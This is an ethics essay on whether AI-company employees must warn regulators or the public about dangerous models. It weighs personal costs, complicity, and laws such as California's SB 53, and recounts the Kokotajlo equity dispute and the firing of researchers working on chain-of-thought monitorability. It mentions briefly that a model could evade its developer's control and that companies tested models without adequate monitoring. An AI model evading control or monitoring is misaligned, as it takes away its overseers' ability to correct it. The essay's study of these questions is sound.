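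In philosophy, "fanaticism" means preferring a tiny chance of enormous value to a guarantee of modest value. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives are worse. On this argument, people who avoid fanaticism must turn down trade-offs that look attractive, and must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd weight to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings also depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

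Someone who holds the capped view can accept all these arguments about which prospect is better, agree that speaking has the better expected result, and still deny that the tester does wrong by staying silent. The cap limits what she owes without changing what would be best, and speaking remains admirable.

The last row of the table shows a worse problem with the cap. If the tester were certain to save a million people by giving up her career, it would be very hard to believe that keeping quiet was not wrong. Raising the cap until it protects people only from death or torture avoids that result, but then it protects few insiders, because most of them risk their jobs and savings rather than their lives. The higher cap would also make the long shot a duty again. That duty was objectionable because the chance of success was tiny and unsupported, which a limit on personal sacrifice does not address.

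It is better to limit which chances count. An insider need not act on a chance she has no evidence for, even if her warning might conceivably save the world. If she can describe who would act on the warning and why they might be able to stop the release, her estimate deserves weight even when it is low. This condition is much weaker than De George's requirement of likely success, and the tester's 13 percent could satisfy it. Wilkinson's complaint about absurd sensitivity would still apply to a sharp numerical cut-off, but less clearly to a rule that gives estimates less weight as the evidence for them gets thinner.

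### Why the law may not enforce the duty

*Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle* (Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu, 2010) argues that, for whistleblowers in general, a positive moral duty to do good or prevent harm by blowing the whistle might be defensible, but that it is not feasible to put this duty into law. The paper sorts the rights and duties involved in whistleblowing into a cluster about justice and a cluster about benevolence. Legislation had developed to deal with justice, and Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu saw a tendency to extend it to benevolence.

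An insider who warns of serious harm can be compared to the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger. Some countries make such help a legal duty. In France and Germany, for example, it is a crime not to help a person in danger when one could do so without serious risk to oneself. An insider who would lose her livelihood could plausibly claim a similar exemption, so a law on the same model might cover only disclosures that carry little personal risk.

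Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu argued that a legal duty to blow the whistle would have to meet three criteria, and that it met none of them. One criterion is that the law must be able to specify who should know what. This would be difficult for the researcher whose thirty colleagues saw the same results, because some may have read the file closely while others only glanced at a chart. Laws on reporting child abuse are easier to apply because they specify which professions must report and where. There is no equally settled list of the signs that an AI model is dangerous.

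The law must also minimise the risk to the whistleblower. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), American whistleblower protections were generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large models. Protection also tended to depend on whether the person raised an approved topic and followed the established procedure. It would be unfair for a state to punish an employee's silence while leaving her employer free to punish her for speaking. Better protection would remove that unfairness, but it would not clarify what each employee should have known.

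The remaining criterion is that the law must deal adequately with mistaken concerns. The tester could be wrong about the water plants. If the law punished silence but not false alarms, cautious employees would report every odd result, and regulators would struggle to find the serious reports. If it punished false alarms too, an employee with ambiguous evidence could be prosecuted whether she reported it or not.

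These are good reasons not to make silence a crime, but they don't show that silence is morally acceptable. An insider usually knows whether she read the file and whether she has an innocent explanation for it, even if a court could not find out.

The philosopher Candice Delmas examines the common belief that citizens have a civic duty to report crime and corruption. The usual argument is that everyone benefits from peace, security and the rule of law, that crime and corruption undermine them, and that the authorities cannot fight either without information from the public. Delmas accepts a narrower duty, under which citizens must report to the authorities only if the conduct is really wrong and the authorities have shown both the will and the power to hold wrongdoers to account.

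Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu treat weak protection for whistleblowers as a reason against a legal duty. For Delmas, it is also evidence that the authorities may be the wrong people to tell. When the authorities are undependable and the wrongdoing is the government's own, she thinks that citizens must go to the public instead, even if doing so is risky or illegal. A heavy enough personal burden can still override this duty.

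Delmas also thinks a public report is worthwhile even if the wrongdoing continues, because people who know about it can make better collective decisions. If that is right, De George's fifth condition is too narrow. The tester might fail to stop the release but still help a city take precautions at its water plant.

Her argument doesn't apply directly to AI companies. She limits the duty to inform the public to cases of government wrongdoing, and she expects a different answer for private crime. A dangerous model may also be legal. But voters and legislators have to decide how to govern AI, and they will decide badly if the people who know about the dangers never tell them.

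### Smaller duties that remain

An insider may be permitted not to tell the press about a danger because doing so would harm her too much, but that does not by itself permit her to do nothing. Scheffler's test compares silence separately with each better alternative, and permits silence only if no alternative would avert harm greater than k times the loss it would impose on her. So she cannot justify not writing to a regulator by citing what a newspaper interview would have done to her.

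A similar comparison applies to smaller acts, if they would help at all. Suppose a colleague of the tester speaks out, and the company says the colleague is making things up. The tester could confirm to the board or a regulator that the results exist. She would risk less than by speaking first, and it might make a real difference to whether anyone believes the warning. If she has good reason to fear that even a confidential confirmation would expose her, she may be free to refuse that too, but she would have to consider the risk of this particular act. She could still decline to join in when managers disparage her colleague.

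The duty to answer truthfully has a different basis. If a member of the board's safety committee asks the tester whether any tests failed and she says no, she has lied as well as failed to prevent harm. According to Hurka, philosophers disagree about whether a person's own losses can ever justify breaking a duty not to do something, such as killing or lying. Some think these losses count as they do against a duty to help, but must be greater because the duty is stronger. Others think they never count. On either view, a risk large enough to excuse her from volunteering the results may not be large enough to excuse the lie. She might decline to answer until she has spoken to a lawyer, provided the committee would not take her refusal to mean that every test had passed.

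Keeping records is often the least demanding of these duties. The tester can write up her trials accurately in the company's own system, keep the messages in which she raised the problem, and refuse to delete or soften an inconvenient result. She does not have to take files home, which may be unlawful. Records prevent harm only if somebody uses them, but they give an investigator a year later a much better chance of finding the truth. Since the tester has to write up her work anyway, it is hard to see what loss could excuse her from doing it honestly.

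An employee who performs many small duties, such as helping colleagues and answering inquiries, may end up losing as much as if she had gone to the press. Hurka considers a limit on the total that anyone must sacrifice in a lifetime, but someone who had reached it would be free to let a child drown rather than spend a dollar. He describes a better approach, in which k rises with what a person has already given up. An insider who lost her last job for speaking could then refuse to make a large sacrifice that a colleague would have to make, though she would still have to answer honestly if a regulator called.

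The adjustment may also work in the other direction. Hurka suggests that people who have wrongly favoured themselves in the past may have less freedom to do so again. If an insider ignored a safe chance to write to a regulator in the spring, and by autumn only a riskier warning will help, they may therefore have to accept a greater loss than a colleague who has only just learned of the danger.

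## What speaking out costs AI employees, and whether the cost excuses silence

The tester's losses in the water-plant example were invented. Real AI employees' losses are harder to measure because there are few cases and the parties dispute some of them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. If he refused, the company could cancel his vested equity, the share-like rights he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity's value at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo, who said it made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth,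 did not sign.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in *Vox*, including a clause that stopped people who signed from mentioning the agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within days the company told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the company's retreat to media coverage and say that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

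The loss a person has reason to expect when she decides can excuse her silence, even if it never comes. Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but in April 2024 he had good reason to think the money was gone. A colleague who left that summer had much less reason to fear losing hers. The secrecy clause had also made the threat more effective, because people who were leaving could not easily find out how others had fared.

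Kokotajlo risked the money to stay free to make a disclosure later, though his refusal was not itself a disclosure. An employee who already knows of a serious danger has an especially strong reason to refuse such an agreement, because once she signs, any warning will break a promise and may bring a lawsuit.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to interpret. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside auditor. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. All three wanted to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering). In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models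 whose reasoning people cannot read.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times, the security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked to see their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

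OpenAI said it parted ways with the three researchers because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and each describes a different reason.

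- Korbak says that the company told him, only orally, that it had fired him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Wang says that OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not the problem.
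- Balesni says that OpenAI fired him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", in the words reported by the Free Press Journal. He says that the company had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed its secrets from what he shared.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their own work on limits across companies. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and said that the company was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety groups. They wrote that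 former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day. In the statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that Balesni maintained the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

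On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

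On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The three researchers called the terms a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. The blogger thezvi largely agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He noted that the pilots were short and gave assessors no access to the company's internal messaging, but he welcomed them as a first step.

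Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. The researchers have given specific accounts that OpenAI could rebut, but they have an interest in how people see them. OpenAI may have evidence that it won't publish for privacy or security reasons, but it has asked the public to take its word. By their own account, the researchers were not whistleblowers in the usual sense, because they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens to people who disclose a danger, but better evidence that an employee may lose her job over contact with outsiders that she believed the company had approved.

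Colleagues can be afraid without settling the dispute. Someone who follows the rules is safe if OpenAI is right, but may not be if the researchers are. An insider who thinks each account equally likely has reason to expect more risk than she did in September, and Korbak and colleagues complained that she can't tell what is allowed. But her fear is a better excuse for avoiding informal chats with an outside researcher than for not writing to a regulator.

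### How often whistleblowers suffer retaliation

A handful of cases at one company cannot show how common reprisals are. Researchers have collected more evidence in other industries, but the results depend heavily on whom they count.

The best-known study is "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors or the federal securities regulator did. In 82 percent of the cases in which the researchers could name the employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

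That figure comes from big scandals and from publicly named employees, who are the most exposed to reprisals. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013), by the British charity Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, analysed a wider sample of 1,000 cases from the charity's advice line. Most of these workers had raised their concerns internally, and 15 percent reported being dismissed, although people who call an advice line are more likely than others to be in trouble. Senior staff were more likely to lose their jobs.

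Surveys produce higher figures because they also count milder treatment. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's Global Business Ethics Survey, 79 percent of American employees who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. Respondents may have meant anything from dismissal to being left out of meetings. Some of the rise may reflect changes in what people regard as retaliation.

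An insider deciding whether to speak can therefore best judge her risk from the group that most resembles her. The 82 percent figure is a fair warning if she plans to accuse her company in a newspaper under her own name, but it greatly overstates her risk if she plans to write confidentially to an official. None of these studies followed AI researchers, whose skills are in unusual demand. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. He later started an investment fund that managed more than a billion dollars, which shows that dismissal need not end a career, though he is hardly typical.

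Money influences whether people speak out. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in industries where the government was not a major customer. Healthcare workers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in "The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing" (2021) that when an American state's unemployment benefits became more generous, workers there filed more complaints about dangerous workplaces. Both studies suggest that some silent employees would speak if they had less to lose, though neither can show whether their silence is justified.

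### Lost wealth and lost livelihoods

The dollars an insider gives up are a poor measure of the well-being they lose. A common assumption in economics is that every halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. By Kokotajlo's estimate, his $2 million in equity was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Losing it would have left 15 percent, which is equivalent to halving their wealth 2.7 times. For someone with $20 million, losing $2 million is equivalent to only 0.15 of a halving. On this assumption, the loss would hurt Kokotajlo about eighteen times as much.

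People live on their future earnings as well as their savings. Suppose a researcher in Kokotajlo's position can expect to earn $300,000 a year for another twenty years. Ignoring tax and interest, that adds $6 million to his $2.35 million of savings and shares. Losing his $2 million of equity takes him from $8.35 million to $6.35 million, or 0.4 of a halving. If he keeps the equity but the industry shuts him out, and he earns $100,000 a year instead, he falls to $4.35 million, or 0.9 of a halving. Losing the career is more than twice as bad as losing the shares. The most important question is therefore whether an insider could find comparable work afterwards, and the amount of equity she would lose is little guide to that.

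Unvested equity is an even weaker excuse. An employee receives these shares only if she stays, so they are pay for work she has not done. If she leaves with $4 million due over the next four years, she can spend those years working for another employer, and her loss is the difference in pay. That may still be painful, particularly if she took out a mortgage expecting the money, but she is giving up a chance to become rich rather than becoming poor. People are entitled to give their own interests extra weight because they need room to live by their own values, and few people need a fourth million dollars for that.

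Some AI employees intend to give most of their money away. If an insider would donate $2 million to effective health charities, and saving a life costs about $5,000, her silence might save 400 people. Their deaths would count at their ordinary weight, without the multiplier k. On the scale used for the tester, 400 deaths equal 16,000 bad years, while her warning would avert 13 on average.

If donations count in favour of silence, a generous employee has a better case for it than a selfish one, and a company could keep its staff quiet by hiring people who give a lot to charity. The employee should count only the money she is likely to give, and allow for what she could donate from another job. Even so, the calculation may favour silence. Most people would still think there was something wrong with taking money on condition that she hid a danger, however well she spent it. The duty to prevent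 harm cannot easily explain that judgment, so if the judgment is right, it must have another source.

### High pay and chosen terms

High pay reduces the harm of speaking out only if the employee has saved some of it, so that she can live for longer without work. Critics of silent insiders sometimes say that such well-paid people can't complain about what they would lose by speaking out, but a new recruit with a large salary and student debts has no savings to live on.

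Employees do not agree to become whistleblowers by accepting high pay from an AI company. Another version of the argument treats that pay as compensation for risk, as it is for a deep-sea diver. But AI companies pay so much because they compete for scarce skills, not to compensate staff for the danger of warning the public, and their contracts require secrecy. An employee whose job is to find dangers, however, may have taken on more responsibility than her colleagues.

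The argument that employees chose their terms is more plausible. Someone who joined a leading AI company at the end of 2026 had read about the Hugging Face attack, the resignations and the firings, so she knew that she might learn something the public ought to hear and might suffer for disclosing it. Because she agreed to keep secrets, she can hardly be surprised by lawful consequences such as losing unvested shares. But knowing that an employer may retaliate unjustly does not make the retaliation fair, just as walking home through a dangerous district is not consent to robbery. Nor did she choose any terms that the company first showed her on her last day at work.

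Foresight may matter more for how an employee arranges her life. Suppose two colleagues earn the same salary, but one keeps a year's expenses in the bank and the other buys a house she can afford only if the company's shares keep rising. If both discover the same danger, the saver can afford to speak out and the buyer can't. Comparing only their losses would give the buyer a better excuse for silence because of a financial risk she chose to take.

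A fairer rule would count only the loss she would have faced had she prepared reasonably. It would not require anyone to foresee a serious illness or a collapse in the housing market, and it would require less of someone who joined in 2019, when few people thought anyone at an AI company might need to give a warning. The rule should also count her children's needs in full, because they had no say in buying the house, even if it doesn't fully count her embarrassment at selling it.

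### When colleagues face unequal losses

The same disclosure can therefore be a duty for one colleague and optional for another. Suppose three people on the tester's team have the same evidence, and each is considering reporting it to a regulator, either under her own name or in confidence. Each would be acting alone, and her report would avert 13 bad years on average. As before, the losses are invented and the multiplier k is 10, so she has a duty to report if ten times her expected loss is less than 13. If she reports in confidence, there is a one in five chance that the company will identify her, so her expected loss is a fifth of what she would lose by giving her name.

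| Colleague | Loss if named (bad years) | Named report | Expected loss if confidential | Confidential report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior scientist with large savings | 1 | Required | 0.2 | Required |
| Junior engineer with student debt | 3 | Optional | 0.6 | Required |
| Researcher on a work visa with a sick child | 8 | Optional | 1.6 | Optional |

A visa holder who is fired for speaking out may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on the common H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A citizen who loses her job can usually keep the company's health insurance for 18 months if she pays the full premium, but a visa holder may have to take her child out of the country before the same option helps her much.

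Seniority can strengthen or weaken the duty to warn. A senior scientist usually has more savings, and officials are more likely to believe her, so her warning can do more good. But she may also have more unvested equity to lose and, if the British advice-line cases are a guide, a greater chance of dismissal. On balance, she will usually have a stronger duty than a junior engineer, because the additional money she risks matters less to her than a salary does to the engineer.

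People accept in other situations that one person can have a more demanding duty than another who knows just as much, even if this may seem unfair between colleagues. A strong swimmer must go into the lake to save someone, while a person who can barely swim may stay on the bank but must still call for help. Similarly, the visa holder may be free not to write to the regulator but still have a duty to tell the senior scientist what she knows, if she can do that safely. The senior scientist should keep the visa holder's name out of the report and should not expect her to share the risk equally. Joint letters can spread the burden further, though signing is riskier for some people than for others.

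An employee who tells herself she would never work again if she spoke out should ask what happened to people with her skills who left in similar circumstances. She should also get legal advice, because she may be overestimating the danger or may have protection she doesn't know about.

### How legal protection creates duties

Protection can make an optional report a duty by reducing the insider's expected loss. Suppose a statute gave the junior engineer back pay and her old job if the company retaliated, reducing her loss from 3 bad years to 1. Ten times 1 is less than 13, so a named report, which had been optional, would become a duty. Suppose the statute reduced the visa holder's loss only from 8 to 6, because a court might take years to compensate her and she has 60 days. A named report would still be optional for her, but her expected loss from a confidential one would drop from 1.6 to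 1.2, which is just enough to make that report a duty.

Legal protection can turn a permission to warn into a duty only for the disclosures it covers. If a statute covers reports to an attorney general but not interviews with journalists, an insider may have a duty to write to the attorney general but remain free to refuse the interview.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that ordinary American whistleblower law does little for AI insiders, because it protects people who report breaches of the law, and the risks that worry insiders often break no law. Most private employees in the United States also work "at will", so an employer may dismiss them without giving a reason unless a specific law forbids it, which makes the real reason hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company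 said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

Three laws or proposals address AI insiders more directly.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act |
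| EU Whistleblower Directive, as extended to the AI Act | Covers AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors, applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Pending, not law | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, legal violations, and failure to respond to specific dangers |

SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and probably an engineer in another department who comes across a worrying file. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general labour law still protects other employees, but only if they report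 what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

The harm threshold is also high. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

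The Act would cover the water-plant tester's job but might not cover her evidence. She fears that the model will help a human saboteur. Because he would be directing the attack himself, the danger may not be on the Act's list unless poisoned water counts as a chemical weapon, even if thousands of people fell ill. She would have a better chance with the Act's other ground, a breach of the company's safety framework. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, so if leaving out her results broke the company's framework, she could report that to the attorney general.

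SB 53 does help covered employees prove retaliation. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the Act protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to the press or to a private auditor such as METR. The Act would therefore do little to protect the three OpenAI researchers for their conversations with Greenblatt. They could rely on it only if they had raised a sufficiently serious danger internally and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

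SB 53 may not last in its present form. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would undo most of the main state AI laws. Even if the whistleblower provisions survived, employees could no longer report violations of those requirements, because the requirements would no longer exist.

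The European rules cover more people. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and an employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that it acted for another reason. An insider may go to the press if she has first told the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months. She can do so at once if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. No contract can waive these rights, including an agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo.

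But the directive covers breaches of the AI Act, not dangers in general. This gap is smaller than it sounds because the Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Location is a more serious limit for many insiders. Member states enforce the protections through their own courts, so an employee in Paris can rely on them far more easily than one in San Francisco, where much AI development takes place.

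The federal bill would fill much of the gap in American law, because it is not limited to safety staff and does not require that the danger be illegal. It would not protect someone who went to the press. According to The Legal 500, Senator Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a sponsor must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear how the party would approach AI.

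A company could reduce its employees' risk without waiting for Congress, as Casar's group asked Altman to do. But OpenAI already says that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and the three researchers' case depends on who decides why they were dismissed. A promise would protect staff better if an independent arbitrator could hear their complaints and order the company to compensate them. Until then, a salaried safety researcher in California with savings may already have a duty to tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, while a contractor at the same desk, who has the same evidence but no protection under SB 53, may still be free to say nothing.

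## The argument from complicity

An insider who takes money to keep a danger quiet seems to do something worse than fail to help, perhaps because she is helping her company do wrong. Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit, by knowingly contributing to it. Michael Davis, who raised three paradoxes against De George's test, built a rival account of whistleblowing on this idea. He wrote, in a passage that Oxford University Press reproduces, that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". An insider may be more like someone who helped take down the fence around Singer's pond than like the passer-by, who had nothing to do with the child falling in.

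### Davis's six conditions

The theory that Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, proposed obliges an employee to reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, when:

1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation is legitimate but is doing something seriously wrong;
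4. she believes that, unless she goes public, her own work there will contribute to the wrong, directly or at some remove;
5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

The theory requires that the whistleblower learned the information through her work and joined the organisation voluntarily, so it leaves out a conscript and a burglar who reads the company's files. The organisation must also be legitimate, because a whistleblower is disloyal to a body that had some proper claim on her loyalty. A drug gang has no such claim on a bookkeeper who reports it to the police.

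Davis required wrongdoing instead of the threat of harm that De George had required, and he used this to explain Roger Boisjoly's testimony about Challenger. On his reading, Morton Thiokol was misleading the presidential commission, and Boisjoly's work for the company would have helped it do so if he had kept quiet.

The condition about her own work matters most. According to CIO Wiki's summary of a later chapter by Davis, the point of whistleblowing is less to prevent wrongdoing than to avoid one's own complicity in it. So the employee does not need documents that would convince a stranger. She also does not need strong evidence that her warning will succeed, so the water-plant tester's 13 percent no longer decides the matter. Davis's list also omits internal channels, but it hardly needs them, because if telling her manager would stop the wrong, her work will not contribute to it and she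 has no duty to go public.

### Why cost counts for less

Davis compared the whistleblower to a driver who causes a road accident. The driver must stop, call for help and give what first aid he can, even if this is a heavy burden on him and probably won't help much. People expect less of a bystander who saw the crash.

Scheffler's multiplier k lets people give extra weight to their own interests when strangers need help. It is much harder to defend as a permission to endanger strangers. An accountant whose manager tells her to sign a false safety certificate or lose her job may deserve sympathy if she signs, but few people would say she was permitted to sign. If she had only heard about a false certificate at another firm, few would expect her to give up her job to expose it.

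Suppose, then, that someone who is helping to cause a danger may multiply her own losses by only 2 instead of 10. The tester had no duty to go to the press when k was 10, but now she does, because her loss of 5 bad years counts as 10, which is less than the 13 she would avert. The figure of 2 is invented, like the others, but any multiplier below 2.6 gives the same result.

What an insider stands to lose by warning still matters when she is complicit. Davis required only what a person can reasonably do to put things right, so the duty is still pro tanto. A threat can also make her contribution less voluntary. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but deserves no blame. Dismissal is a much weaker threat than a gun, so it excuses less, and the insider's contribution is still wrong even if she is excused.

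### Kutz, and Lepora and Goodin, on degrees of involvement

Davis's phrase about contributing "directly or at some remove" could cover almost every employee. Two accounts of complicity help identify which employees it should cover and how much is at stake for each.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz observed in *Complicity* (1996) that when large groups do serious harm, each person's contribution is usually distant or marginal, and that ordinary ideas of responsibility deal with such harms badly. The main example in his later book of the same name is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single airman's bombs made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz nevertheless held each airman accountable, on the principle that intentionally taking part in what a group does together is enough, whatever difference one's own share makes.

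For Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, complicity comes in degrees. Their formula, as the blog summary *What is complicity?* sets it out, is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- Responsibility depends on whether the person acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing and knows that the act is wrong.
- Badness is the badness of the main wrong.
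- Contribution is larger when her part is essential, close to the wrong in the chain of causes, or hard to reverse, and when she helped to make the plan instead of following it.
- Shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoers want.

The teller at gunpoint scores zero because his responsibility is zero. Someone who acts freely and knowingly can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoers' purpose. Oddly, the formula gives a positive score to a person who shares the purpose but contributes nothing, although the same framework treats non-contributors as not complicit. The formula therefore makes sense only for people who contribute something.

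### Four employees at the tester's company

Suppose the company releases the model without showing its release committee the results on water plants, and four employees keep working and say nothing. A researcher trained the model and has heard that a test went badly. The tester ran the trials. An author wrote the safety report that the company publishes with the model, and knows it omits the tester's results. An office manager runs the building and has heard some gossip. With badness set at 1 and the other factors scored from 0 to 1, the four employees might compare as follows.

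| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report author | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Researcher | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Tester | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Office manager | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 |

These scores are guesses, and only their order means much. The author gets the worst score, although he built nothing, because concealment is part of the wrong and his report does the concealing. If he had not known about the missing results, his responsibility and blame would both be zero, even though the report would read the same. Once he learned of them, he would be the person best placed to correct the report.

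Kutz's principle gives a less settled answer, because it depends on what the joint project is. If the project is releasing the model, the researcher, the tester and the author all take part, and none of them is excused by the fact that the release would have gone ahead without them. If the project is running the company, the office manager takes part too, which seems harsh. If it is hiding the results, a researcher who dislikes the omission has no part in it. The sensible description is the one that matches what each person means to be doing. That makes the researcher, who comes to work to get a model ready for release, a participant in the release, but not the office manager, who comes to work to run a building.

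Kutz therefore refutes the excuse that one person's share makes no difference, but Lepora and Goodin's formula is more useful for deciding how much each person must be ready to lose. Suppose that k is 2 for the author and the researcher, 8 for the tester and 10 for the office manager. If going to the press would cause each of them 5 bad years, and each warning would avert 13, the author and the researcher would have a duty to go to the press and the other two would not.

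This result is a problem for the view that complicity explains the whole duty to warn. The tester has by far the best evidence but is among the least complicit. The researcher must risk more, but he can report only that he has heard of a bad test.

### Whether building the technology is a wrong

All these scores assume there is a wrong for the employees to be complicit in. Hiding the results is wrong by almost any standard, including the company's own rule that failing results go to the committee. Complicity arguments work best when the wrong is this clear. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*, makes such an argument about civil servants who learn of government wrongdoing. We can tell that a secret torture programme, for example, is wrong without estimating any probabilities.

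Many insiders who spoke in 2026 complained more broadly that the leading companies were running risks nobody should run. Davis's theory requires this belief to be true, and nobody will be able to confirm it in time. But the belief can be true even if the catastrophe never happens. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed. The risk has to be unjustifiable, which depends on its size, on the benefits, and on whether the people exposed to it had any say.

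Employees with the same information disagree about all of these. Evan Hubinger was leading alignment science at Anthropic when he estimated the chance of human extinction at more than 10 percent. Someone can accept such an estimate and still think the work is justified if he believes the risk would be higher without him. On a strict reading of Davis, whether Hubinger's colleagues have a duty then depends on who is right, which none of them can find out. It would be fairer to judge each by the evidence available when she decides. Two careful colleagues could then have different duties because their estimates differ.

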